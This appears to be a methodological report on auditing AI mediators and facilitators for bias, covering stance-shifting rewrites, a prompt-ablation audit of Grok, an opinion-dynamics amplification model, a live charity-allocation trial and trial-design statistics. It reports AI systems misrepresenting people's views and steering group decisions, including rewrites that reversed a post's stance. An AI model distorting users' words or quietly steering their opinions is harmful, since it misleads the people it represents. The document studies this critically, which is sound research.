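*b = average bias + effect of the original stance + effect of the particular text + effect of the prompt wording + error*

The terms for text and prompt prevent 15 rewrites of one post from counting as 15 independent pieces of evidence. Anyone who reuses this formula should code the two stances as −½ and +½, because with the more common 0 and 1, the first term would give the bias for one side only.

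Most combinations of model and topic showed a statistically clear bias, and different companies' models mostly leaned the same way. The biases included shifts towards gun control and against atheism. The Oxford Internet Institute, where four of the five authors work, also lists shifts in favour of marijuana legalisation and feminism and against the death penalty.

Some of these apparent political leanings may be a side effect of tone. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how language models rewrite arguments, discusses the models' tendency towards a positive tone and warns that it could turn an argument against something into one in favour. That would fit the results for Google's gemma-3-12b-it, which shifted Twitter posts in favour of both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. It fits less well with the death penalty, where the models moved texts towards "against". An auditor can separate tone from position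 by including, for each side, both texts that support it warmly and texts that support it by attacking the alternative.

One weakness of the scores is that they measure how confident the classifiers are rather than how strongly the writer feels. One person asked Hillary Clinton's campaign to stop sending emails, adding "I love you, but I need my space" and a hashtag about still voting for her. The message scored 0.718, which rose to 0.984 when a model rewrote it with the words "Can't wait to vote for you". Some of that increase reflects enthusiasm the writer never expressed, but some may only reflect that the second version is easier to classify.

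Tsirtsis and colleagues left reversed posts out of their main analysis, reasonably assuming that people would not publish a post that contradicts them, but reported those posts separately. The table gives the share of posts or sentences that changed sides, according to the classifiers, for gemma-3-12b-it and for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the only proprietary model in the study.

| Topic | Change of side | gemma-3-12b-it | gpt-5.6-luna |
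|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | Against → in favour | 61% | 19% |
| Feminism | In favour → against | under 1% | 1% |
| Gun control | Against → in favour | 32% | 21% |
| Gun control | In favour → against | under 1% | 1% |
| Death penalty | Against → in favour | under 1% | 2% |
| Death penalty | In favour → against | 22% | 11% |
| Atheism | Against → in favour | 1% | 4% |
| Atheism | In favour → against | 19% | 2% |

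Some of these reversals are certainly real. When one model restated a post containing the hashtag "AbortionIsMurder", it used the hashtag "ProChoice". Including the reversed posts did not change the overall conclusions, since most reversals went in the direction of the bias already found in the main analysis. The results in the table also vary considerably between models, and on atheism the small difference for gpt-5.6-luna is in the opposite direction. An organiser therefore can't rely on an audit of somebody else's system.

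Asking a model for its opinions is a poor substitute for testing how it changes people's words. The team also had each model write a statement on each topic and scored the opinion expressed. The correlation between a model's stated opinion and its editing bias was 0.41, which means that the first accounts for about a sixth of the variation in the second. On atheism, the models expressed a favourable opinion when asked but tended to shift other people's posts against it.

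### Finding the instruction that causes a bias

When an audit finds a bias, the next step is to locate its source, and the mediator's instructions are the easiest place to look. The audit of X's "Explain this post" feature is a useful example, although Grok was adding context to posts rather than restating them.

Tsirtsis and colleagues selected 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, each from a different account. They ran each post through Grok five times with X's published instructions. Every answer contained three claims, and another language model, GPT-5.4, classified each of the 1,170 claims as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral.

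For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported it and 4% opposed it. The estimated "support bias", which is the probability that a claim supports a pro-life post minus the probability that a claim supports a pro-choice post, was 0.24 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.38). The corresponding bias in opposing claims was 0.04.

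X's instructions contained four guidelines on what makes a good answer. The team removed one at a time and ran the posts again. Including the guideline to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective" raised Grok's support bias by 0.20, and without it neither bias was statistically significant. Two of the others mainly changed how many claims were neutral.

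The second result is stronger evidence than the first because the removal test used the same posts throughout and changed only the instructions. The first result compared pro-life posts with pro-choice posts, so part of the 0.24 could reflect differences between the posts themselves, for example if one set contained more claims that a search engine can back up. The removal test still covers only one topic, with posts from 2016.

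A mediator's prompt may well contain similar guidelines, such as "highlight common ground" or "keep the tone constructive". Testing four of them takes five runs of the audit, one with the full prompt and four that each leave out one guideline. The method can miss a bias that two guidelines each produce independently, because removing either one leaves the other in place. Knowing the source of a bias also helps settle who has to fix it. This matters more if, as Tsirtsis and colleagues argue, EU law is unlikely to prevent such biases.

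### From one restatement to a group's opinion

An audit gives the bias in a single restatement. In a discussion, people hear several restatements, adjust their views and speak again, and the mediator then restates the adjusted views. Tsirtsis and colleagues model this by extending a formula that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990, which researchers have since tested in experiments with people. Each person's opinion changes from one round to the next as follows:

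*xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ · xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) · Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · yⱼ(t)*

Here *i* is the person whose opinion we are following, *j* stands for each person who influences them, and *t* is the number of rounds. Person *i*'s opinion after *t* rounds is *xᵢ(t)*, on the scale from 0 to 1, and *xᵢ(0)* is their starting opinion. Their stubbornness, *λᵢ*, is the weight they keep giving to that starting opinion. *Wᵢⱼ* is the share of attention that person *i* gives to person *j*, and these shares add up to 1. *Σⱼ* means the sum of the terms for every *j*, and *yⱼ(t)* is person *j*'s opinion as the AI presents it.

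In the simplest version, the AI changes each opinion by the formula introduced earlier, *y = m·x + (1 − m)·ν*, where *m* is the share of the opinion that survives and *ν* is the AI's neutral point. Putting this into the first formula gives

*xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ · xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) · m · Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · xⱼ(t) + (1 − λᵢ) · (1 − m) · ν*

The new opinion is now a weighted average of the person's starting opinion, the other people's real opinions, and the number *ν*. The *ν* term is the "invisible neighbor" mentioned earlier, because the formula would contain the same term if everybody had one more neighbor with a fixed opinion *ν* and a share (1 − *λᵢ*)(1 − *m*) of the total weight.

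The audit supplies the AI's part of this model. If we fit a straight line to *y* against *x* for all the texts, its slope is *m*, and *ν* is the score at which the restatement matches the original. A slope above 1 would mean that the mediator exaggerates opinions on both sides, as GPT-5.4 did in Liu and colleagues' study, and the simple formula would not apply. For their simulations, Tsirtsis and colleagues used curves fitted to their data instead of straight lines.

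### A worked case

Suppose everyone in a group has a stubbornness of 0.3 and listens equally to all the others. The AI preserves 90% of each opinion (*m* = 0.9) and has a neutral point of 0.8. The group's average opinion starts at a balanced 0.5.

An audit of these people's opinions would measure a one-off bias of (1 − 0.9) × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.03. In each round, a person gives a weight of 0.30 to their starting opinion, 0.63 to the other people's opinions and 0.07 to the AI's neutral point. The group's new average is therefore 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.63 × the old average + 0.07 × 0.8.

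| Round | Average opinion | Shift from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | – |
| 1 | 0.521 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.534 | 0.034 |
| 3 | 0.543 | 0.043 |
| Equilibrium | 0.557 | 0.057 |

The average would have stayed at 0.5 without the AI. The final shift is about 1.9 times the one-off bias. In general, this amplification is (1 − *λ*) / (1 − *m*(1 − *λ*)), which is 0.7 / 0.37 here. This formula holds when everyone is equally stubborn and receives the same total attention.

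The AI's influence is amplified because, by the end of the process, other people's opinions contain the same mixture of starting opinions and AI influence as one's own, so listening to them adds nothing new. The final average then depends only on the two fixed sources, the starting opinions with a weight of 0.30 and the AI with a weight of 0.07. The AI's weight looks negligible in any one round, but its share of the final average is 0.07/0.37, or 19%.

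The effect is smaller when people are more stubborn. With *m* = 0.9, amplification occurs only if stubbornness is below about 0.47. If stubbornness is 0.6, the final shift would be smaller than the bias in a single restatement.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated the process on real social networks, mainly a Twitter network of about 81,000 users, with gemma-3-12b-it editing some users' posts. When it edited the posts of 60% of users, the long-run shift was at most 8.9 times the one-off bias. Because this figure is a ratio, it can be large even when the one-off bias is tiny. In the simple formula, a factor of 8.9 would need a stubbornness of about 0.1 or less, which means people give almost no weight to their original opinions.

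### How far the results carry over to small groups

The main audit used Twitter posts, which differ from remarks in a meeting, and its instructions were different too. The models had to keep the writer's meaning but also "improve" the post, polish it or make it more engaging, and an engaging post is often a more forceful one. *Can You Say This for Me?* (2026) describes SecondVoice, a system that voices people's points for them in live meetings. It is instructed to prefer natural wording to "robotic, formal, or overly forceful phrasing", and to link each point lightly to the discussion without changing its meaning. Those instructions might reduce exaggeration, or they might make a sharp objection sound like a mild comment. Linking points to the discussion could also introduce errors that no test on isolated posts can cover.

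How much a restatement distorts also depends on how much text the model receives. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political proposals, and compared these with AI versions that the same people had been free to edit. Over 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which were which, on 20 measures including opinion, confidence and clarity. The AI versions changed readers' impressions by an average of 10.5 points out of 100 when the AI had only a numerical rating of the writer's opinion, 10.2 when it had bullet points, and 4.8 when it had a full paragraph to rewrite. A mediator that restates complete written answers should therefore distort less than one that expands a vote or a few spoken fragments, which are common in meetings.

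Even the direction of the change varies with the task. Readers in this experiment judged the AI-assisted writers to be 4.5 points more extreme. Abdulhai and colleagues found the opposite when they asked people to write essays on whether money leads to happiness. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among people who relied heavily on a language model than among those without one. It is therefore risky to predict a mediator's bias from published results on other kinds of writing.

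The classifiers may be less accurate in an audit than their reported accuracy suggests, because Tsirtsis and colleagues measured it on texts written by people. Half the texts scored in an audit are written by a language model, whose style could itself raise or lower the scores. Their test with ideological instructions is somewhat reassuring, since the scores moved as expected. An organiser can run a similar test with a deliberately slanted version of the mediator to check that the scoring detects the bias.

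Having a language model score the restatements doesn't solve the problem. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) found that rewording a political statement without changing its meaning could change how a model judged its stance. An audit that relied on such a scorer might report a shift in opinion where only the wording had changed. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the correlation between off-the-shelf models' ratings of summaries and people's ratings never exceeded 0.4.

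Human readers are the best available check on the automatic scores. Röttger and colleagues' results show that AI changes what people take a writer's opinion to be, not only how a classifier scores it. But they measured how extreme the opinions seemed, so their results do not confirm the particular leanings that Tsirtsis and colleagues found. For a local audit, a few people could score a random sample of pairs by hand. The figure to compare is *b*, calculated once from the human scores and once from the automatic ones, because a scorer can be right about most originals and still misjudge how the restatements change them.

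In a meeting, unlike in the audit, the author is present and can object. The author should catch many outright reversals but is less likely to catch small shifts. Röttger and colleagues asked participants to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but participants changed it only 23% of the time.

Finally, small groups usually stop after a few rounds, before the bias can build up much. Two rounds of statements, as in the Habermas Machine, are typical, and in the worked case two rounds produce a shift of 0.034, barely more than the one-off bias. The simple formula applies to five people who listen equally to one another, but real groups have dominant members, and people respond to reasons as well as to each other's positions. For a short discussion, the bias the audit measures directly is a better guide than any amplified figure.

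A shift of 0.034 would also be impossible to notice in one group. If individual opinions have a standard deviation of 0.25, the averages of randomly chosen groups of five will differ by about 0.11 by chance. Averaging across 500 groups with the same mediator removes almost all of that random variation but leaves the shift.

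## Running a controlled trial with live groups

The charity study by Parisi and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which appeared at the 2026 FAccT conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, is the most useful example so far of a trial with live groups. It found steering that the usual measures would have missed, although the evidence is weaker than it first looks.

In November 2025, 879 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants, helped divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. They worked in groups of three over three rounds, and each round presented three of the charities. Each member privately divided a budget among the three, the group discussed the choice by text for up to five minutes, and each member then divided the budget again. The group's allocation was the average of its members' final answers.

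Study 1 had 68 groups and compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators, all with the same one-sentence prompt. Study 2 had 225 groups and used only Gemini. Each group had one round with no facilitator, one with a "summarisation" facilitator that recapped people's views, and one with a "principles" facilitator that watched for listed problems, such as hasty agreement or one person dominating. The prompts in Study 2 described both facilitators as neutral and told them not to introduce ideas of their own.

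### Assigning groups to conditions

The organiser should choose at random which groups get the mediator. If groups choose for themselves, those that disagree most may be the ones that want help, and a comparison could not separate the mediator's effect from the effect of that disagreement. The organiser has to assign whole groups rather than individuals, because everyone in a discussion hears the mediator.

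In the charity study, every group experienced all three conditions in random order. This lets researchers compare consensus within the same group, and it spreads the effects of practice evenly across the conditions. Practice did matter, since agreement after the unfacilitated discussions was higher in the third round than in the first. The disadvantage is that habits carry over. A group that learns from a facilitator to propose exact percentages may keep doing so in the next round without one, which makes the conditions look more alike than they are. If a group makes a decision only once, it is simpler to give each group a single condition.

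Study 1 had no unmediated control group, so its results could show how the models differed from one another but not what effect any of them had. Parisi and colleagues report that Gemini in Study 1 raised allocations to an animal welfare charity relative to all-human discussions, but the only all-human discussions were in Study 2, with different participants. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation, because it compared a new facilitator with earlier ones and had no groups without a facilitator.

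Comparing mediated groups with a control group that has no mediator shows what happens when an organiser introduces one, but not whether the mediator's words or its mere presence made the difference. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a study of how chatbots influence individual users' views on policy, dealt with a similar problem by having its control participants chat with the same chatbots about travel. For groups, the equivalent might be a mediator that keeps time and invites people to speak but never restates anything.

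Organisers should also expect to lose groups. Parisi and colleagues excluded a whole group if one member dropped out, and lost 21% of their participants in Study 1 and 15% in Study 2. If people drop out independently, a 21% loss in groups of three means that only about 7.5% of individuals dropped out. With the same individual dropout rate, about a third of groups of five would be lost. In a trial that assigns each group to one condition, organisers should report losses by condition, because a mediator that drives dissatisfied people away would leave groups that look unusually harmonious.

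### Recording what moved

Each person should rate the options privately before and after the discussion, so that the organiser can compare where the group started with what people chose in private afterwards. The charity study collected both ratings, but its participants also knew that groups with greater agreement would have more say in the final payout. Some may therefore have changed their allocations to match the others and give the group more weight. This is not a problem for a study of decisions, since the allocations determined where the money went. To find out whether opinions changed as well, an organiser can add a private question at the end with no reward for agreement.

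The study's main outcome was the change in a 0–100 consensus score based on Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement between raters. This score does not show what people agree on, so a trial meant to detect steering must also record each option's final share or rating and whether it rose or fell. In the street-closure example, this means separate ratings for closure, speed humps and no change.

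The organiser should write down the outcomes, the expected direction and the statistical test before seeing any results. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) did this for one hypothesis in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, a trial with 138 groups in which facilitation did increase consensus. For a mediator, the predictions can come from the earlier audit of its restatements. If the audit found that they lean towards closure, the trial should test whether groups shift towards closure.

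### What happened to the money

These are the main results of Study 2, where all three conditions used the same groups.

| Average per round | No facilitator | Summarisation | Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in consensus score | 7.1 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| Consensus score after discussion | 95.9 | 96.1 | 95.0 |
| Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |
| Messages from participants | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
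| Words from participants | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words from facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| Inequality in messages (variance) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Neither facilitator significantly increased consensus. Parisi and colleagues describe the effects as consistently positive, but the average gain with the principles facilitator was the same as with no facilitator. There was little room for improvement because about half of the rounds ended in perfect or almost perfect agreement. A task with more conflict might have given a different result.

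The Global Fund for Women, which supports women-led organisations, received a smaller share of the budget when groups had a facilitator. The drop was 3.8 percentage points with the summarisation facilitator and 5.5 with the principles facilitator. Three charities shared each budget, so the average share was 33%, and a loss of 5.5 points is about a sixth of that.

The charity's cash loss was small. Study 2 paid out about $9 per round, and the charity appeared in about 75 rounds of each kind, so the two facilitators together cost it roughly $65. Over both studies, it still received $838, slightly more than a ninth of the total. Nobody who looked only at the payouts would have suspected anything, because the shift is visible only in comparison with the discussions that had no facilitator.

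Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator. Those who said they cared about the outcome were especially unlikely to prefer the rounds without one. People who preferred the summarisation facilitator praised the structure it gave the discussion in 141 comments and mentioned inclusivity in 90. Those who preferred the principles facilitator praised its questions in 134 comments and mentioned inclusivity in 106. Parisi and colleagues call inclusivity the primary reason for preferring a facilitator, but it is the most common reason only if one combines the two sets of comments.

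The discussions themselves did not become more equal. The variance in the number of messages per person hardly changed, and participants wrote about one message fewer per round. The summarisation facilitator wrote 59% of the words. Parisi and colleagues call the contrast an "illusion of inclusion". The contrast depends partly on the type of question, because when participants rated each round separately, they felt slightly less heard with a facilitator than without one. The claim that people trusted the process more under the conditions with the most steering also needs caution, since the published questionnaires contain no question about trust.

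### Whether restated outliers explain the shift

Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators moved money by repeating unusual proposals, which then served as anchors or seemed more legitimate.

One of their transcripts from Study 1 shows how this could happen. A group was dividing its budget between two animal charities and one that houses orphans. The participant called Bear had chosen 40/40/20. Alligator had chosen 50/50 for the animals but said, "I can definitely change". Gemini restated both proposals and pointed out that Alligator's might leave the orphans with nothing. Bear then offered to move to 50/50, Gemini put 50/50/0 to the group, and everyone accepted. But Gemini also asked whether anyone wanted to argue for a small share for the orphans. All three participants had preferred the animals from the start, so they might have agreed on the same split without help.

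In an unfacilitated group in Study 2, by contrast, one member had given nothing to the Global Fund for Women because its purpose seemed "too vague", but the group settled on another member's proposal of 20%. These transcripts are only illustrations, and the mechanism has some problems as an explanation of the overall result.

Unusual proposals can be high or low, so repeating them would make allocations more varied. It would lower one charity's average only if facilitators repeated low proposals more often or low proposals were more persuasive. Parisi and colleagues show that phrases such as "20 split" and "allocate 50" were common in the facilitators' messages about the charity, but they do not count high and low proposals separately.

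The size of the shifts does not fit especially well either. If restating were the main cause, the summarisation facilitator should have had the larger effect, because it restated more, but the principles facilitator did. That facilitator reacted most often, 636 times, to agreement that seemed premature or lacked reasons. Asking a group to justify a quick agreement might also move money, even when no outlier is involved. However, the difference between the two facilitators' effects is small enough to be chance.

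Parisi and colleagues also note that the facilitators shifted allocations most for the charities whose allocations varied most without a facilitator, and they suggest restatement as an explanation. Chance alone would produce the same pattern, because averages of highly variable numbers differ more from one sample to the next. A trial could test the restatement explanation directly by comparing two versions of the same facilitator, one of which is not allowed to repeat any numbers.

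### How far to trust the steering result

Parisi and colleagues say openly that the steering analysis was exploratory. They had planned the study around consensus, and calculated the number of groups it needed with this formula:

*G = (z₁ + z₂)² / d²*

*G* is the number of groups and *d* is the smallest effect worth detecting, measured in standard deviations. *z₁* depends on the risk of a false alarm the researchers will accept, and *z₂* on the chance they want of detecting a real effect. They wanted an 80% chance, so *z₂* is 0.84. For Study 1, with *d* = 0.35 and *z₁* = 2.39, the formula gives 86 groups. For Study 2, with *d* = 0.19 and *z₁* = 2.24, it gives 264.

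About enough people signed up for the two studies, but after dropouts only 68 and 225 groups finished. That lowers the chance of detecting the target effects to about 69% and 73%. The shortfall is modest, but a small effect on consensus could have gone undetected.

The sample for the steering result was effectively much smaller. Each group saw each charity only once, under one condition, so no group served as its own control. The comparison for the Global Fund for Women was between about 75 groups with a given facilitator and 75 different groups without one.

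Another concern is that nine charities and two strategies give 18 chances to find a shift. Even if no facilitator had any effect, there would be a 60% chance of at least one result below the usual threshold of *p* = 0.05, assuming the comparisons were independent. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.003. Parisi and colleagues report *p* < 0.001 for the Global Fund for Women, which is below the corrected threshold.

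It passes, that is, if the *p*-value is right, which depends on what the test counted as one observation. Members of a group influence one another, so three people do not provide three independent pieces of evidence. The design effect expresses how much this matters:

*design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · r*

Here *m* is the number of people in a group, and *r* is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variation in answers that lies between groups. For groups of three, the design effect is 1 + 2*r*. If *r* is 0, three people count as three observations. If everyone in a group gives the same answer, *r* is 1 and the design effect is 3, so the three people count as one observation. In the charity study, *r* was probably close to 1 after the discussions, since about half of the groups ended in almost perfect agreement.

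Kahan and Morris (2013), in *Assessing potential sources of clustering in individually randomised trials*, explain that researchers must account for clustering if people in the same group have similar outcomes and also tend to receive the same treatment. Both conditions hold whenever a whole group talks to one mediator, even if the group was formed at random. Brown, Hedeker and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for Context in Randomized Trials after Assignment*, simulated trials with groups of 40 formed after randomisation. With an intraclass correlation of only 0.1, ignoring the groups in the analysis produced about five times as many false positives as there should have been.

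Parisi and colleagues treated the group as the unit when analyzing consensus. For the steering result, they used Welch's *t*-test, which compares two averages without assuming that both sets of numbers are equally spread out. They do not state in the paper or its appendices whether they applied it to 75 group averages per condition or to 225 individual answers.

The reported numbers make it more likely that the test was done on individuals rather than groups, but they don't prove it. With 75 groups per condition, a shift of 3.8 points reaches *p* < 0.001 only if the standard deviation of the group averages is about 7 points or less. That seems low given the published transcripts, in which one group's members began by giving the charity 40% to 60% of the budget and another group agreed on 20%. With 225 individuals per condition, a standard deviation of 12 points would be low enough.

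A great deal depends on the answer. If the tests used group averages, the chance of finding at least one *p* < 0.001 among 18 comparisons with no real effects is under 2%. Suppose instead that they used individuals and that *r* was 0.9. The design effect is then 2.8, and a nominal *p* of 0.001 corresponds to a real one of about 0.05. The chance of at least one such false alarm in 18 comparisons rises to about 60%. (Both figures treat the comparisons as independent, which is only roughly true because the shares in each round add up to 100%.)

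The second facilitator's result is not independent confirmation of the first, because both comparisons used the same unfacilitated discussions. If those groups happened to be unusually generous to the Global Fund for Women, both facilitators would appear to have reduced its share.

Anyone with the data could settle much of this quickly by averaging the three final allocations in each group and repeating the test. Until then, the result is good evidence that consensus scores can hide a change in what groups decide, and a plausible but unconfirmed example of a facilitator causing such a change. Researchers running a new trial could predict in advance that the charity's share will fall and test only that.

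The study also had no human-facilitated groups for comparison, which Parisi and colleagues justify by the cost of hiring professionals for five-minute meetings. So even a confirmed shift would not show that AI facilitators steer opinion more than human facilitators do. *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, by Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, describes an experiment with 671 participants that compares automated moderation with human moderators, both online and face to face. An organiser who already employs human facilitators needs that comparison more than a comparison with unfacilitated groups.

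### How many groups a trial needs

Suppose an organiser wants to be able to detect a shift of 5.5 points between groups with a mediator and groups without one. The number of groups needed in each arm, meaning each condition of the trial, is

*n = 2 · (z₁ + z₂)² · σ² / Δ²*

where *Δ* is the shift and *σ* is the standard deviation of the group averages. We assume that *σ* is 15 points. For a single comparison at the usual threshold of 0.05 and an 80% chance of detection, *z₁* is 1.96 and *z₂* is 0.84, so *(z₁ + z₂)²* is 7.85. The answer is 2 × 7.85 × 225 / 30.25, or about 117 groups per arm. With three people in each group and two arms, that is 702 people who complete the trial. If the trial loses 21% of its groups, as Study 1 did, the organiser has to recruit nearly 890.

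Small changes in the assumptions have large effects on this number.

| Trial | Groups per arm |
|---|---|
| Shift of 5.5 points, standard deviation of 15 | 117 |
| Same, but with a standard deviation of 10 | 52 |
| Same as first, but looking for a shift of 3.8 points | 245 |
| Same as first, but with 18 comparisons and a Bonferroni threshold | 219 |
| Same as first, but adjusting for private ratings before the discussion | 75 |

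Collecting ratings before the discussion also reduces the number of groups needed, as the last row shows. If the groups' average ratings before and after the discussion have a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the earlier ratings removes 36% of the variation in the later ones, so the trial needs 36% fewer groups. The steering comparison in the charity study used only the final allocations, so it didn't benefit from this reduction. The row with 18 comparisons shows how many more groups a trial needs if its question isn't chosen in advance.

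Making groups larger does not make up for having too few of them. When *r* is 0.9, doubling every group from three people to six reduces the variance of the group averages by less than 2%, because the extra people mostly repeat what their group has already shown.

Many organisers cannot run a trial of this size. With ten groups per arm and a standard deviation of 15 points, a trial is reasonably sure to detect only a shift of about 19 points or more. A council with so few groups could pool its results with those of other councils that use the same mediator, or rely mainly on an audit of restatements. It should not report that a trial with ten groups per arm found no steering.

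The safest simple analysis is to calculate one average per group and compare the averages. More elaborate methods analyse individuals and account for the grouping, but they can be unreliable when there are few groups. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* treats 40 groups in total as the minimum for using these methods without a further correction. By that standard, 64 of the 99 published trials it reviewed had a raised risk of false positives.

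### Separating a lean from the effect of being facilitated

Groups with a mediator may differ from groups without one because the mediator's wording leans towards one option. They may also differ because the mediator asks questions and slows the discussion down, which might give people time to raise objections they would otherwise keep to themselves. An organiser can reduce bias in the wording by changing the instructions or the model, but the effect of facilitation would remain even if every restatement were accurate.

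A trial can isolate the effect of a mediator's lean by giving some groups a mediator that slightly favours one option and other groups a mediator that favours the opposite option to the same degree. The mediators are otherwise identical, so researchers can then attribute differences between the groups to the lean.

Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, used this design with human moderators. In 2007, 107 students in a politics course at Yale discussed what coursework they should have to do. The researchers divided them into 24 groups and randomly assigned each a moderator who argued for option A, argued for option B or stayed neutral. The moderators followed scripts to reduce the effect of charm or skill. Students stated their preferences privately before the discussion and voted by secret ballot afterwards, and the result was binding on the whole class.

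In the first discussion, participants chose between three short papers and one short paper plus a long one. With neutral moderators, 17% voted for the option with the long paper. When the moderator argued for it, support was about 20 points higher. Arguing for the three short papers raised their support by 14 points, but the statistical evidence for this was weak. That option already had 83% of the vote in the neutral groups, which left little room for an increase. In the second discussion, about exams, one option had 94% support in the neutral groups. A mirrored trial works best on questions where opinion is fairly evenly divided.

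Spada and Vreeland did not adjust for the grouping of students, arguing that this was unnecessary because the groups were formed at random. By Kahan and Morris's criterion, they should have adjusted, because everyone in a group heard the same script and then talked to one another. Spada and Vreeland's *p*-values are therefore probably too small. They also had no groups without a moderator, so they could estimate the effect of a moderator's lean but not the effect of having a moderator.

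A full design therefore has four arms. In this invented example, groups discuss closing a street and then rate their support for closure from 0 to 100. The bias column comes from an audit of each mediator's restatements.

| Mediator | Directional bias | Average support for closure |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50 |
| Leans towards closure | +0.10 | 58 |
| Leans against closure | −0.10 | 48 |
| Ordinary version | +0.02 | 54 |

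The two leaning mediators differ by 0.20 in bias and their groups by 10 points in support, so each 0.01 of bias corresponds to half a point of support. Halfway between them, where the bias would be zero, support is 53, which is 3 points higher than with no mediator. This difference is the general effect of being facilitated. The ordinary mediator raised support by 4 points, of which 1 came from its bias of 0.02 and 3 from the general effect.

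In this example, a better prompt would remove only a quarter of the shift. A trial with just the ordinary mediator and a control group would have measured the same 4-point shift but not shown its cause. The calculation assumes that support changes in proportion to the bias. That might not hold for a strong bias, which could provoke resistance, so the biases in the mirrored versions should be close in strength to those that audits find in ordinary mediators.

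The mirrored arms also need relatively few groups. If a lean moves groups by 5.5 points in each direction, the two arms differ by 11 points. With a standard deviation of 15, detecting that difference takes about 30 groups per arm, compared with 117 per arm for a single shift of 5.5 points. Detecting a general effect of 5.5 points would take about 88 groups in each of the two leaning arms and in the arm with no mediator.

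A live trial is difficult because the organiser has to expose people to a deliberately slanted mediator. Spada and Vreeland did not tell their students that they were in an experiment, but had approval from Yale's ethics committee, avoided misleading arguments and balanced the two leanings so that the moderators would not change the final result. A public body would find it much harder to justify doing this to residents in a binding consultation. It could instead recruit paid volunteers to discuss a question that has already been decided, tell them beforehand that some mediators may be slanted, and explain afterwards which version they had. The warning might make them more alert than real participants, in which case the trial would underestimate the effect.

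## What other experiments with live groups have found

Each experiment below measured part of what the trial just described would measure, though none had all four of its arms. Together they give a rough idea of how far an ordinary, supposedly neutral AI shifts people's opinions.

### Opinion change with the Habermas Machine

Tessler and colleagues trained the Habermas Machine to write statements that people would endorse, but participants' opinions also changed. The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In the three main cohorts, the researchers asked 1,692 of them for their positions before and after a session of about an hour on three questions. They used these ratings to calculate a "group agreement" score, the percentage of members on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a group that splits four to one scores 60.

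The score rose by about eight points on average. In the first cohort, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. The more someone endorsed the final group statement, the more their later position reflected the other members' initial views.

Participants noticed only some of this movement. They reported that their view had not changed after 60.3% of rounds, and that it had moved closer to the group's after 30.1%. But after 66.6% of rounds, they chose the final group statement over their own original text as the best expression of their current view. So in at least a quarter of rounds, people must have said both that their view was unchanged and that the machine's statement expressed it better than their own words did. They may have given these answers because the machine writes well, or because their opinions had shifted without their noticing.

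The researchers also ran a comparison without mediation, in which 372 people in 75 groups rated one another's written opinions instead of the machine's statements. Group agreement did not change, so reading other people's opinions is not enough to produce convergence. The comparison did not test whether an ordinary discussion would produce it, because participants never talked to one another or replied to what they read.

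There is also some evidence that the convergence has little to do with AI. In rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, opinions converged to a similar degree. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the procedure may be the cause, since a mediator hears everyone privately and then proposes a statement. The analysis was exploratory and covers only the rounds that the human mediators won.

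As opinions within groups converged, they moved on balance towards the initial majority. About 77% of rounds began with some disagreement. Depending on the cohort, the initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. Yet the revised statements, as described earlier, gave minority opinions more than their proportional weight. These findings are compatible, because a statement that gives the minority a weight of 0.36 still gives the majority 0.64. An auditor who finds that a mediator's statements favour dissenters therefore cannot conclude that dissenters are winning people over.

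### The citizens' assembly and the test for AI bias

The most interesting results for an organiser worried about steering come from a virtual citizens' assembly that the team ran in April and May 2023. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for such assemblies, found 200 people representative of the UK population. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks, without expert testimony. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could check whether opinions in separate groups moved in the same direction, and they did on five of the nine.

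| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for the first two rows and marginal for the other three. Opinion on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free universal childcare rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings could have been due to chance.

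On asylum and national pride, support rose from under half to over half, which would have changed the headline result of a real consultation. A general tendency to move towards the majority view could explain the shift on prisons, where most people agreed from the start. It explains the shift on asylum less well, unless many participants began as neutral.

According to the paper's summary, the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI". To test this, the team used a program that converts a text into 768 numbers representing its meaning. For each question, they drew a line from "disagree" to "agree" through the space defined by these numbers and located every opinion and group statement on it. They gave each group a bias score, the fraction of its statements that fell on the "agree" side of the group's median opinion. If the machine's bias were causing the shifts, groups with higher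 bias scores should contain more people who changed their view towards agreeing.

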